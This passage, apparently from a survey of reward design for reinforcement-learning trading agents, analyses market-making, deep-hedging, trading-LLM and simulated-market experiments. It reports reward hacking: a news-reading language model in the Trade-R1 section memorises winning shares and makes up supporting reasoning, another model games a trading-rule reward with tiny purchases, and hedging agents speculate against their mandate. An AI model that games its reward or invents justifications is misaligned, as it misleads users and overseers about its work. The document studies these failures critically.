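One of Sadighian's other rewards counted profit only when the agent closed a position. Agents trained on it held positions for long periods, however large their unrealised losses became. This reward favours waiting for a recovery, because an agent isn't penalised for a loss until it closes the position. The most successful reward gave a fixed bonus for closing a trade above a profit target and a fixed penalty for closing one with a loss beyond a small threshold. Agents trained on it were profitable in 11 of 24 runs.

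Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, compared reward functions in an artificial market of interacting traders. His own reward function subtracts a penalty that grows as the inventory approaches a threshold, and the threshold rises with the agent's cash. The threshold affects only the reward and doesn't cap the position.

| Reward | Return | Average inventory |
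|---|---|---|
| Spread earned minus hedging costs | −0.5% | 16,569 |
| Asymmetric damping | 17.3% | 2,975 |
| Penalty on all inventory | 1.0% | −32 |
| Adaptive penalty, weight 0.2 | 28.1% | −183 |
| Adaptive penalty, weight 0.5 | 15.3% | 199 |
| Adaptive penalty, weight 1 | 1.7% | −8 |

The reward in the first row, which the thesis calls "PnL" (profit and loss), leaves out changes in the value of the inventory, so its failure is weaker evidence against plain profit than the name suggests. Hedging lowers this reward and holding inventory does not affect it, so the best policy is never to hedge. This closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimisation sacrifices whatever the reward omits. The agent's results may have been worse than the table suggests, since its average wealth in the tests was 17% below the starting amount, which is hard to reconcile with a return of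 −0.5%.

Elsewhere in the thesis, Fernández Vicente tested plain profit as the reward by setting the weight of the adaptive penalty to zero. That agent earned a good return of 24.5% but did badly on its mandate, because its inventory varied widely. A small penalty weight of 0.2 gave a higher return and a smaller inventory, which again suggests that the plain-profit agent hadn't fully learned to maximise its own reward.

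In these tests, asymmetric damping was profitable but controlled inventory poorly, contrary to Spooner and Savani's findings, probably because Fernández Vicente set η to 0.1 instead of 0.6. At 0.1, speculating on a price rise breaks even when the chance of a rise is only 53%, so a weak signal is enough to make it worthwhile. On HSBC shares, Spooner and Savani's agent changed its behaviour at about 0.1, and they found that the right value differed from one share to another.

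### What replayed order books leave out

Spooner and Savani, Guo and colleagues, and Sadighian all tested their agents on replayed markets, which don't react to the agent's orders. The first two papers argue that these orders are too small to matter. This is reasonable for a single order of 1,000 shares, but less convincing when an agent has accumulated 10,000 shares and has to sell them all at once, as a speculating market maker eventually does.

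Sadighian partly corrected for this. When an agent closed all its positions at once, the simulator made the price 0.01% worse for each successive position, so the tenth sold at about 0.1% below the starting price. He noticed that agents then relied more on ordinary quotes. Guo and colleagues set trading costs to zero.

Replay also leaves out competitors, who might respond to the agent's quotes by offering better ones. On balance, it probably understates the cost of speculation. In a real market, an agent rewarded for plain profit might learn to hold less inventory, because building and selling a large position would cost more. If it did build one, it could lose more than in the simulation.

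### How a hedging agent learns to speculate

Suppose a bank sells a call option that lets a customer buy a share for $100 in three months. If the price rises to $120, the bank loses $20 on the option, so it holds some shares to offset the loss. The standard method, delta hedging, sets the holding equal to the sensitivity of the option's value to the share price. This is about half a share when the price is near $100 and approaches one share as it becomes certain that the customer will use the option.

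Deep hedging replaces this formula with a neural network that chooses how many shares to hold based on the share price, the time left and similar information. Training adjusts the network over many thousands of simulated price paths to improve a risk-adjusted score of the bank's final result after it settles the option. Unlike simple delta hedging, the method can allow for trading costs and complicated price behaviour.

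Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Hedging* that the S&P 500 index had risen over the previous ten years. They warn that a simulator fitted to such data, in which prices also tend to rise, can teach an agent that holding the index and selling put options is profitable. The agent can then improve its score by doing both, regardless of which option the bank wanted to hedge.

For an exponential utility function and no trading costs, Buehler and colleagues show that the trained strategy splits exactly in two:

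trained strategy = true hedge + speculative strategy.

The speculative strategy is what the agent would do if the bank had sold nothing at all.

For example, suppose the bank's options behave like a debt of 50 shares, and the share price change over the period is normally distributed with a mean of $0.50 and a standard deviation of $5. Holding 50 shares removes all the risk. With a risk aversion λ of 0.001 per dollar, the agent holds an extra

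0.50/(0.001 × 5²) = 20

shares. Halving the risk aversion doubles the extra holding to 40 but leaves the true hedge at 50. If the rise in past prices was luck and the real mean is zero, the extra shares add risk and earn nothing. Average returns are very hard to estimate, so a bank that relies on this strategy is taking a risk it can't measure well.

### Removing the drift from the simulator

Buehler and colleagues' remedy is to reweight the simulated training paths. They first train an agent that holds no option to hedge, so it learns only to speculate. They then weight each path by the marginal utility of the agent's final result on it, meaning the value of one more dollar. An extra dollar is worth less after a gain than after a loss, so paths on which speculation made money count for less and those on which it lost money count for more.

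Suppose a share rises by $10 on 60 of 100 paths and falls by $10 on the other 40. The average change is +$2, so a speculator would buy. With exponential utility, the method gives each rising path a weight of 0.83 and each falling path a weight of 1.25. Each group now has a total weight of 50, so the average change is zero. The paths remain realistic because the method never alters a price.

Buehler and colleagues prove that no trading strategy makes money on average under the new weights. When there are trading costs, the method only needs to shrink the drift until it is too small to cover them. They then train the hedging agent on the reweighted paths.

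The researchers tested the method on two simulators, one a statistical model fitted to the Euro Stoxx 50 index and the other a neural network. On the first, they trained a new speculator after the reweighting, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. But they had doubled its trading costs, which makes any remaining drift harder to exploit. On the second, agents hedged an option with a fixed payout. The final results of the agent trained on reweighted paths varied less than those of the agent trained on the original paths. When the researchers subtracted the speculative strategy from the original agent's trades, its results almost matched those of the agent trained on reweighted paths, as the theory predicts.

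Another experiment changed the probabilities of the paths slightly, in a direction chosen to hurt the original strategy. The original strategy's results became much worse, while the new hedge's barely changed. The paper shows these results only as profit charts and doesn't report positions, so the size of the speculative bets is unknown.

### Whether deep hedging is speculation in disguise

Horikawa and Nakagawa raised a broader concern in 2024. *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) summarises their claim about complete markets, where trading can reproduce every option exactly. If such a market also offers a trade that costs nothing to enter and scores better than doing nothing under the chosen risk measure, the difference between the deep hedge and the exact hedge is a trade of this kind. The exact hedge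 already removes all the option's risk, so an agent can improve its score further only by adding a separate bet.

Real markets are not complete, so a trained hedge might also differ from delta hedging because it hedges better. François and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with changing volatility, fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The average daily return was 0.06%, or about 15% a year. Each agent hedged one three-month call option on a $100 share and could borrow at most $100. The agents minimised CVaR, and the researchers varied the fraction of worst cases that it averages.

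| Cases that count | Average profit from departing from the delta hedge | Rank correlation with the delta hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 80% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −$0.04 | 0.94 |
| Worst 5% | −$0.37 | 0.97 |

When the training objective counted half or more of the cases, the agents' positions were almost unrelated to the option. François and colleagues conclude that these agents had mostly abandoned hedging. Their extra trades made money on average but could lose a great deal in bad cases. When the objective counted only the worst 15% or fewer, the agents followed the delta hedge closely and gave up a little average profit to reduce large losses. For the agent trained on the worst 5%, the average loss in those cases was about 4% lower than with delta hedging.

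This evidence is clear because the mandate was to hedge. A correlation of −0.27 with the standard hedge is a failure to do so, whatever the bank's appetite for risk. The standard for market making is less definite. Spooner and Savani write that an advanced market maker may choose to hold inventory to exploit clear trends, so a large position is not always a fault in market making.

The borrowing limit probably determined how many shares the speculating agents bought. Their average profits were almost identical even though their risk measures differed widely, as would be expected if they all bought as many shares as they could. François and colleagues don't report the positions directly. With the $3.16 received for the option and $100 of borrowed money, an agent could buy about 1.03 shares at the start. A call on one share never needs a hedge of more than one share, so the limit let agents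 buy almost nothing beyond a full hedge. The experiment therefore suggests that these agents tend to borrow up to the limit, but it couldn't have shown whether they would take on extreme leverage if allowed to.

François and colleagues suggest that removing the drift might not be enough to prevent speculation. In their example, the agent trained on the worst 50% of cases makes extra trades that look just like speculation but fall outside their formal definition of statistical arbitrage, because the trades are slightly risky under CVaR. This objection seems mistaken for that agent, because Buehler and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any strategy with a positive average gain, so their method would remove the $1.37. That method would not correct a risk measure that leaves out some losses, such as value at risk.

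CVaR grows in proportion to the position, so once a speculative trade looks better than doing nothing, only the borrowing limit caps its size. This may be why the agents switched so abruptly from speculating to hedging when the CVaR level was tightened somewhere between the worst 50% and the worst 15% of outcomes. A simulator with a stronger upward drift would move that switching point, so a CVaR level strict enough to produce a sound hedge in this market could still lead to speculation in another.

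## Comparisons of reward functions on historical prices

Researchers can't calculate which position a reward favours with historical prices, the way they can with synthetic ones, so they usually keep the data fixed, change the reward and compare the resulting agents. They have tried this with currencies and shares, and more recently with language models that read the news.

### A Sharpe ratio for each step

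Profit is a convenient reward because it can be calculated at every step, whereas the Sharpe ratio is calculated from a whole series of returns. John Moody and Matthew Saffell's *Learning to Trade via Direct Reinforcement* (2001) uses a step-by-step version, the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes the ratio.

The program keeps a running average *A* of the returns and a running average *B* of the squared returns. After each return *R*ₜ, it moves both a small fraction η of the way towards the new values:

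*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ + η(*R*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁)

*B*ₜ = *B*ₜ₋₁ + η(*R*ₜ² − *B*ₜ₋₁).

With interest left out, the Sharpe ratio so far is *A*/√(*B* − *A*²). The reward is the rate at which this ratio changes with η, for very small η:

*D*ₜ = [*B*ₜ₋₁(*R*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁) − ½*A*ₜ₋₁(*R*ₜ² − *B*ₜ₋₁)] / (*B*ₜ₋₁ − *A*ₜ₋₁²)^(3/2).

*D*ₜ is quadratic in *R*ₜ, whereas a profit reward is linear. If the record so far is profitable, *D*ₜ peaks at *R*ₜ = *B*/*A* and falls for larger returns.

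The formula also implies a preferred position. Suppose an asset has an average return μ and an average squared return *m*. Considering one step at a time, the expected reward is highest at a leverage of

*L* = μ*B*/(*Am*).

If an agent has long held a leverage of 1, then *A* = μ and *B* = *m*, and its best leverage is 1. If it has long held a leverage of 5, then *A* = 5μ and *B* = 25*m*, and its best leverage is 5. The reward encourages the agent to keep its existing leverage because the underlying ratio does not depend on leverage.

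Luck changes the leverage that maximizes expected reward. If a poor run halves *A* and leaves *B* unchanged, that leverage doubles. If *A* falls to zero or below, expected reward keeps rising as leverage increases, so an agent with a losing record has the same incentive to go to the position limit as one trained on profit. Goetzmann and colleagues found a similar incentive for fund managers who start a measurement period badly.

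### Adding penalties to a profit reward

Saidd enabled the eleven terms of the currency agent's reward in seven stages, starting with profit alone. Each agent traded euros against dollars using hourly prices from 2022 through 2024.

| Reward | Return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 27.79% | 10.48% | 0.412 |
| Stage 2 | 12.20% | 8.60% | 0.237 |
| Stage 3 | 41.20% | 5.44% | 0.638 |
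| Stage 4 | 43.21% | 5.68% | 0.687 |
| Stage 5 | 41.74% | 4.12% | 0.589 |
| Stage 6 | 24.58% | 7.70% | 0.410 |
| All eleven terms | 57.09% | 2.31% | 0.765 |

The full reward did best, but adding penalties didn't steadily improve the results. All the figures come from the prices the agents trained on, so they don't show that any agent could trade profitably on new data.

Saidd attributes the uneven pattern to interactions between the reward terms. Chance in training could also explain it, because each row comes from a single random seed. In a separate comparison of rules for adding to positions, an agent with all ten actions earned only 13.08%. If that agent also had the full reward, then the returns of two nearly identical set-ups differed by 44 percentage points, almost the whole range of returns in the table.

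Changing the available actions also had a large effect. With the full reward but only three actions, the agent's return fell to 33.21%, while its Sharpe ratio rose to 2.433 and its largest drawdown shrank to 0.29%. The Sharpe ratios are doubtful, however, because the ten-action agent's annual return of 14.82% and volatility of 4.11% give a ratio of about 3.6, not the reported 0.765.

The simulator allowed leverage of up to 30. Saidd doesn't report how much the agents used, but the benchmark results allow a rough estimate. A buy-and-hold strategy made one trade, with a turnover of 0.11 and an annual volatility of 0.89%. If turnover is the value traded divided by capital, this position was 11% of capital, and a fully invested one would have had a volatility of about 8%. The full-reward agent's volatility of 4.11% then suggests an average exposure of roughly half its capital.

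Exposure stayed so far below the cap because the agent opened positions of a fixed base size and could add to them only a limited number of times. Even an agent trained on profit alone had little opportunity to reach a leverage of 30, so this experiment can't show whether it would have done so.

### Profit against risk-adjusted rewards

*The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (Bertašius, 2025) compared rewards on the same currency pair, using 15-minute prices and testing on about a year of later data. Exposure could not exceed 100% of capital. The table gives averages over five random seeds for the best version of each type of reward, with drawdowns as a share of starting capital.

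| Reward | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 9.27% | 1.14 | 7.6% |
| Sortino ratio | 2.17% | 0.30 | 10.0% |
| Profit minus penalties for risk, costs and drawdown | 6.58% | 0.96 | 4.0% |
| Larger of an expert score and a learned estimate of it | 6.26% | 0.77 | 8.6% |
| Profit minus that of an expert who knows the trend | −3.07% | −0.34 | 11.5% |

The Sortino ratio resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only losses as risk. The agent trained on it had a lower return, a lower Sharpe ratio and a larger drawdown than the agent trained on profit. Bertašius recommends profit-centred rewards unless the user has strict risk limits. The mixed reward had by far the smallest drawdown, so explicit penalties may be more useful than a ratio when the mandate limits losses.

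These agents could only be fully long, fully short or out of the market, so the profit agent's success doesn't show that a profit reward leads to safe position sizes. Dividing each agent's return by its Sharpe ratio gives a volatility of about 8% for the profit agent and 7% for both the Sortino agent and the mixed-reward agent. The rewards therefore produced similar overall risk, as expected when every open position is the same size.

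The reported returns are probably too high as well. Bertašius saved a model after each of 50 training episodes, tested them all, and apparently used the test data to pick the best. Among 50 independent models with no skill and a volatility of 8%, the best would earn about 18% on average. Successive models from one training run resemble each other, so picking the best raises the return by less than this, but a return of 9.27% still isn't strong evidence of skill.

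### Loss aversion and overconfidence

Investors tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) built this into the reward by multiplying every loss by a factor λ between 1 and 3. It modeled overconfidence through the agent's exploration rather than its reward, by making the agent try fewer random actions after recent gains.

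The data were a synthetic random walk of 200 prices, which means the right policy is easy to calculate. Each price change was random with a standard deviation of 1, so holding *q* shares had an expected reward of about

−0.4(λ − 1)*q*

per step. For any λ above 1, the best policy was to hold nothing and finish with no gain or loss. He reports that no setting was consistently profitable and that the largest values of λ gave worse results. The losses therefore came at least partly from poor learning.

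Loss aversion wouldn't control position size well even if the agent learned perfectly. Like asymmetric damping of a market maker's inventory profit, it only raises the confidence an agent needs before it goes to the position limit. With λ at 2, a long position facing a rise or fall of equal size breaks even when the chance of a rise is 67%.

Agents that began with five or ten shares did much better than those that began with none. He suggests that an initial holding helps the agent learn. A simpler explanation is that this price path happened to rise. An initial holding has no expected profit on a random walk.

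### One reward in rising and falling markets

An agent's exposure can also change because of its training data. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Factor Representation and Decision Making in Stock Markets Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to divide money between shares and a risk-free asset. It could not borrow or sell short, so its maximum exposure was 100%. A chart shows exposure close to that limit in 2006 and 2007, then several sharp drops between 2008 and 2010. (The paper gives the data period as 2007 to 2019, which doesn't fit the earlier dates.)

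Dong and colleagues interpret the drops as the agent becoming more conservative after the financial crisis. Another agent, trained only on the rising market of early 2006, kept holding shares aggressively during the crisis and did worse than buy-and-hold. A third, trained on the crisis period, avoided much of the later decline but fell behind when the market recovered in late 2010.

The lower exposure after 2008 isn't enough to tell which reward the agent was following. The paper treats maximising log wealth as equivalent to maximising the sum of returns, but the two can lead to different positions. With exposure capped at 100%, both are maximised by full exposure to the earlier asset with a 5% return and 20% volatility. If its volatility doubles, the best exposure for log wealth falls to about 31%, while the best exposure for the sum of returns stays at 100%. But an agent trained on the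 sum of returns would also cut its exposure if it had learned to expect falling prices.

### Language models trained on market returns

A language model can explain its trades, but a reward based only on returns does not depend on whether the explanations are true. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to choose Chinese shares from daily news and market data. Its basic reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300 share index. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

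A share can rise for reasons unrelated to the model's analysis, but training still reinforces that analysis. Sun and colleagues call the result reward hacking, in which the model memorises shares that did well in the training period and makes up reasons for buying them.

To remedy this, they check the reasoning as well as the return. A program first searches the input, which averages about 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text), for passages about the chosen shares. A second language model then scores how well the passages support the reasoning, how well the decision follows from the reasoning, and how well the passages support the decision. The average of the three scores, *s*, is between 0 and 1.

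Sun and colleagues tested two ways of combining *s* with the market reward *r*. One adds 2*s* to *r*. The other multiplies gains by 0.5 + *s* and losses by 2 − *s*. With the worst possible reasoning (*s* = 0), a gain of 10 counts as 5 and a loss of 10 as −20. With perfect reasoning (*s* = 1), they count as 15 and −10.

Multiplying *r* by *s* would let the model reduce the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the average reasoning score was 0.711 for profitable decisions and 0.578 for losing ones. With the asymmetric version, the score for losing decisions was 0.966.

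The asymmetric reward has its own weakness, which is that gains count for more than losses when *s* is above 0.75. With perfect reasoning, an even chance of gaining or losing 10 has an expected reward of 2.5, and doubling the bet doubles that expected reward. A model that argues well therefore has an incentive to choose volatile shares, even if they have no expected advantage over the index.

Sun and colleagues trained the models on Chinese data up to June 2025 and tested them on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025, with five random seeds per reward.

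| Model or index | Chinese return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Reasoning score | US return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local share index | 17.91% | 3.31 | 4.15% | – | 10.43% |
| Before training | 32.60% | 2.79 | 9.84% | 0.897 | 16.90% |
| Market return only | 37.62% | 3.03 | 10.86% | 0.437 | 12.63% |
| Fixed bonus | 39.38% | 3.07 | 11.97% | 0.956 | 11.40% |
| Asymmetric reward | 37.76% | 3.04 | 12.04% | 0.974 | 15.34% |

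Training on market returns halved the reasoning score, and the share of hallucinated content rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. This is good evidence that the explanations became unreliable, but weaker evidence that the model was memorising past winners, since a low score could have other causes.

The other two models score high partly because they were trained on the same kind of score. The check also doesn't measure whether an argument predicts returns. A model that buys a share because its price has been rising could pass all three tests if the input mentions the rise. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset point and leave open whether longer training would teach the model to exploit the checker.

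All three rewards increased the drawdown on Chinese shares. The asymmetric reward produced the largest drawdown, which is consistent with the incentive to choose volatile shares, but the fixed bonus produced one almost as large. On US shares, the untrained model earned more than all three trained models, although its lead over the asymmetric version was well within the variation between runs. The portfolios used no borrowed money, so the experiment tested the models' choice of shares but not their use of leverage.

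### When a language model chooses the position size

In *Towards Smarter Trading*, Li (2026) let a smaller language model choose how many shares to buy or sell. The model traded five US stocks, one at a time, and could not borrow. The first stage of training rewarded correct formatting, suitable length, accurate use of the data and compliance with trading rules. The second stage introduced the reward for profit.

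In early runs, the model learned to make tiny purchases. The rules rewarded any valid purchase within the budget, so these were the safest way to collect the reward. Li corrected this by penalising purchases below 5% of the account and giving the largest bonus to those between 5% and 15%. A misspecified reward can therefore make positions too small as well as too large.

Li reports that profit training then led the model to place larger orders and more orders that exceeded its available cash. The share of valid answers fell from 34.3% after 500 steps of profit training to 31.4% after 1,000, then rose to 51.3% after 2,000. The simulator rejected invalid orders, so orders that exceeded the model's cash never created leveraged positions. Li attributes many of these orders to the model's weak arithmetic, so they are poor evidence of a preference for leverage.

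The profit reward also understates large losses. It compares the account after five trading days with what it would have been worth without the trade. If the difference is a fraction *x* of the account, the basic reward is tanh(*x*/0.02), which levels off near 1 and −1. Suppose a trade has a 90% chance of gaining 1% of the account and a 10% chance of losing 10%. It loses 0.1% on average, but its expected reward is

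0.9 × 0.46 − 0.1 × 1.00 ≈ 0.32.

The reward therefore favours frequent small gains with rare large losses, much like selling insurance against crashes.

Li also trained a version that had to spend all its cash on each purchase and sell its whole holding in each sale. The test period ran from November 2025 to March 2026.

| Strategy | Return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the amount | 1.96% | 9.23% |
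| All in or all out | 3.17% | 12.19% |
| Buy and hold | 3.14% | 13.09% |

Li describes choosing the amount as a way to control risk by giving up some return. A simpler strategy of keeping 70% of the money in the five shares and the rest in cash would have had a similar effect, earning about 2.2% with a drawdown of roughly 9.2%. The model's smaller drawdown may therefore reflect lower exposure rather than skill in choosing when to trade.

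### Separating skill from exposure

An agent's return over a test period is roughly

exposure × market return + skill + luck.

If the market rises 20%, an agent with no skill earns about 10% at half exposure and 40% at a leverage of 2, before borrowing costs. A reward function that leads to larger positions will therefore look better when tested on rising prices. Testing on a single rising market isn't enough to tell whether the extra return came from skill or from larger positions, because either could produce it.

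Subtracting the index return doesn't fully solve this, because some shares move more than the index. In Sun and colleagues' test, a share that moved 1.5 times as much as the Chinese index would have beaten it by about 9 percentage points, even if it was chosen without skill. Comparing the eight answers to each prompt, which Sun and colleagues say removes the market trend, removes only the part common to all eight portfolios. In a rising market, an answer with shares that are more sensitive to the market still gets a higher reward.

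On Chinese shares, the index also had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of their models. Ignoring interest, an investor could have matched the asymmetric model's return by holding the index with about 2.1 times leverage, and the drawdown would have been roughly 9% instead of the model's 12%.

Choosing a favourable share can exaggerate an agent's success even more. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combine return, downside risk and two market-relative measures in one reward. They report an annual return of 36.4% on shares in the chipmaker Broadcom and compare it with the S&P 500's historical average of 10–12%. Holding Broadcom over the same period would be a better benchmark. They argue that single-measure rewards encourage reward hacking, but they don't test their agent against one trained on profit alone.

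Training the same agent with five random seeds instead of one shows how much its results depend on chance in training, but not how much they depend on the particular prices, which are the same for all five. In Bertašius's experiment, the profit agent's return varied by about 1.5 percentage points between seeds, while the volatility of its returns was about 8% a year. If an agent's skill added 3% a year and the rest of its return had that volatility, it would take about 28 years of data for the estimate of that 3% to reach twice its standard error.

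A researcher can learn more by reporting the agent's exposure throughout the test and comparing the agent with a passive portfolio of the same average exposure. The test should also include falling markets, where excessive leverage does the most damage. Of these experiments on real prices, only Saidd's explicitly allowed leverage well above 1, but its fixed trade sizes probably kept exposure below 1. Futures and perpetual contracts, which offer high leverage, would allow a more direct test if the agent could choose its own position size.

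## Experiments in which agents' trades move prices

Once an agent's orders can move the price, the risks it takes can hurt other traders. Suppose one group of agents holds shares at a leverage of 10 and another at 5, with the 5% maintenance margin used earlier. If the price falls by 5.3%, brokers liquidate the first group's positions. If those forced sales push the price down by another 11%, the brokers liquidate the second group's positions too. In a simulator that ignored the effect of forced sales on the price, the second group would have kept its positions.

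Price impact discourages large positions, but it also lets an agent profit by moving the price, which is impossible in a replay of historical prices.

### Faster learning and more crashes

In *Stock price formation* (2019), Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues simulated a market in which all 500 traders were learning agents. The agents traded one stock for the equivalent of ten years, through an order book that matched their offers. Each agent used one learning algorithm to forecast the price and another to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The agents couldn't sell short, and they sized their orders in proportion to the cash and shares they had, so their exposure probably never exceeded 100%.

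The trading reward ranked each trade's cash flow, minus the result of not trading, against the agent's past results. The lowest-ranked group scored −4 and the highest scored 4, so a ruinous loss scored the same as any other loss in the lowest group. This is another reward that limits the penalty for large losses, but these agents could not use leverage to exploit that limit.

Lussange and colleagues doubled the learning rate, which controls how strongly new experience changes the policy, for up to 80% of the agents. In other runs, they changed it for all agents. Faster learning led to many more crashes, defined as price falls of more than 20%, and slightly more bankruptcies, but volatility barely changed. The paper gives these results only in charts. A reward that penalised volatility would not have captured most of the added risk.

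The paper doesn't explain why faster learning caused crashes. One possibility is that fast learners forget sooner. In a simple running average, an observation loses half its weight after about 14 updates at a learning rate of 0.05 and after about three at 0.20. Agents that remember only recent prices may react to them in the same way and sell together.

Two other experiments fit this second idea. When Lussange and colleagues made a growing share of agents copy the orders of the richest one, crashes became much more frequent. When they replaced more than half of the learning agents with random traders, crashes almost disappeared, probably because random traders keep buying while others sell. On average, about 23% of agents were bankrupt in the market without random traders. Agents counted as bankrupt if they lost more than 50–60% of their account within a year, so they could fail often without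 borrowing.

### Training on bubbles

Learning can also calm a market. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) placed one learning agent among more than 560 traders that followed fixed rules. Fifty of the rule-based traders knew roughly what the stock was worth and traded towards that value. Five herding traders chased price trends aggressively enough to create bubbles. The simulator burst each bubble by barring these five from trading after 12,000 seconds.

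Once a minute, the agent could buy or sell a fixed number of shares or do nothing. Its reward was the change in the market value of its account. Zhu and colleagues trained five versions with PPO, varying the percentage of training sessions that contained a bubble from 0% to 100%. They tested each version on 1,000 new sessions set up to produce bubbles.

The agent trained without bubbles earned an average of 44.6% of its starting cash per session, while the agent trained only on bubbles earned 98.8%. With the second agent in the market, bubbles were less frequent, about 20% smaller and 26% shorter. The first agent had learned to follow short-term trends. In one published example, it doubled the size of a bubble by buying as the price rose, then lost heavily because it couldn't sell its shares fast enough when the price fell. The second agent sold during the same rise and prevented the bubble.

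Both agents had the same profit reward, so the difference came from their training data. Knowing that an agent maximises profit isn't enough to predict whether it will make a market more or less stable.

The results also suggest that the agents used a lot of leverage, although the paper doesn't report how much. The standard deviation of profit for the agent trained without bubbles was 275% of its starting cash in one trading day. In the published example, the price peaked roughly 5% above the stock's value. To gain or lose 275% of its starting cash on a 5% move, an agent would need a position worth 55 times that cash. Larger bubbles or repeated trades could produce the same swings with less leverage, but an agent's profit could hardly vary so much in a day if it never borrowed.

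The set-up may account for much of this leverage, since the researchers chose both the order size and the starting cash and describe no limit on the number of shares the agent could accumulate. Training on bubbles didn't make the agents' profits much steadier either, as Zhu and colleagues report similar standard deviations for all five.

The paper also doesn't describe any margin calls, which matter for an agent that bets against a bubble. The simulated bubbles burst within the session because the herding traders always had to stop, so the agent could learn that selling early was profitable. In a real market, its broker might liquidate the position before the bubble bursts.

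### Traders defined by their rewards

Some researchers use rewards to create different types of trader. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, start from a reward based on return. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

(*e*ₜ*R*ₜ₊₁ − *c*|*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁|)/σₜ − λ*s*ₜ*e*ₜ.

Here *e* is exposure, *R* is the asset's next return, *c* is the trading cost and σ is recent volatility. The last term penalises exposure during a market crash, when *s* equals 1 instead of 0. Exposure can be 0, 50% or 100%. Changes to this reward define three types:

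- The arbitrageur receives extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading.
- The manipulator receives a bonus of κ|*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁| for changing its position, and discounts the future heavily.
- The herd-follower receives a bonus of κ(*e*ₜ − ½) after prices have risen and −κ(*e*ₜ − ½) after they have fallen.

The herd-follower's bonus can outweigh its expected losses. Suppose prices have risen, κ is 0.5, and the agent expects the asset to lose 0.2 standard deviations. Ignoring trading costs, full exposure scores −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05 and staying out scores −0.25, so the agent buys an asset it expects to fall.

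Apart from trading costs, the starting reward is linear in exposure, so it is highest at either zero or maximum exposure. The experiment capped exposure at 100% and did not allow short selling, so it couldn't show how much leverage any of the three agent types would have taken.

Aldridge and colleagues trained each type of agent separately on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, and the agents' trades had no effect on those prices. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, meaning hours with losses above 2%, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. Arbitrageurs had the steadiest Sharpe ratios where they traded, despite having the most volatile returns. On two of the currencies, the arbitrageur trained with one of the two algorithms learned to hold nothing. These findings come from a single training run per set-up and from inspecting charts, so Aldridge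 and colleagues treat them as hypotheses.

The herd-followers' stress may be brief because of the simulation's rules. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) shows that an agent that sells half its maximum position after every price fall can't have more than two stressed periods in a row, because by then it has sold everything. An agent that had a larger position or sold more slowly could be stressed for longer.

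### What herding does to a market

The second paper adds the missing price response. In its simplest model, the return in each period is

*r*ₜ = β × sign(*r*ₜ₋₁) + news.

Price moves tend to continue (β > 0) when herd-followers outnumber the traders who bet against the last move, and to reverse (β < 0) when herd-followers are outnumbered.

When β is as large as the standard deviation of the news, a price that has just fallen in the herding market falls again 84% of the time, so a run of falling prices lasts on average 1/0.16, or about 6.3, periods. If β has the same size but the opposite sign, the price falls again only 16% of the time and the average run lasts 1.2 periods. Yet single-period returns have the same distribution in both markets.

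An agent that sets its leverage from single-period volatility or value at risk would therefore choose the same leverage in each market. But the model's formulas imply that, over long stretches, price changes vary almost four times as widely in the herding market. The agent would face much larger drawdowns there without exceeding its single-period risk limit.

In this model, Aldridge finds that profit-seeking agents make herding worse. They can follow the herd, bet against it or stay out, and they pay a fee for each trade. Betting against the herd always loses money on average. Following it earns more when more agents do it, because their orders help the trend continue. In one example with a fee of 0.2 per trade, following earns 0.185 before the fee if no other profit-seekers follow, and 0.216 if all of them do.

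The result depends on how many agents follow at the start. When 15% of the learning agents began as followers, the share of followers fell to 0.9%. When 40% did, it rose to 98%, and the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 to 3.6 periods. The all-or-nothing behaviour here is in the number of traders who take part. Each can trade only one unit, so the model doesn't cover how much leverage any of them would use.

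Market makers can shorten the runs because they earn a spread for taking the other side. Without profit-seeking followers, they reduced the average run from 2.6 periods to 2.0. But if there are too many followers, all the market makers leave at once, and they return only after the number of followers has dropped well below the level at which they left.

Zhu and colleagues' experienced agent did make money by trading against trends, probably because their stock, unlike Aldridge's, had an underlying value and other traders pulled the price back towards it. Aldridge notes that betting against the herd might be profitable if her model included such a value. The cryptocurrency data also show little sign of net herding, as hourly returns have no significant tendency to continue or reverse.

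### Hidden leverage from similar models

Even a risk-averse agent can take too much leverage if a calm market lowers its estimate of risk. Qiu and Han (2026) suggest in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* that this danger grows when trading systems process market data in similar ways. Their paper contains a model, hypotheses and a plan for experiments, but no simulation results.

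Each agent in the model forecasts the next return and adjusts its position gradually. If the forecast stays constant, the position settles at the level Merton's formula gives when the agent's estimate of volatility replaces the true value. For the asset with a 5% return and 20% volatility, an agent with a risk aversion of 1 would raise its leverage from 1.25 to 5 if its volatility estimate fell to 10%.

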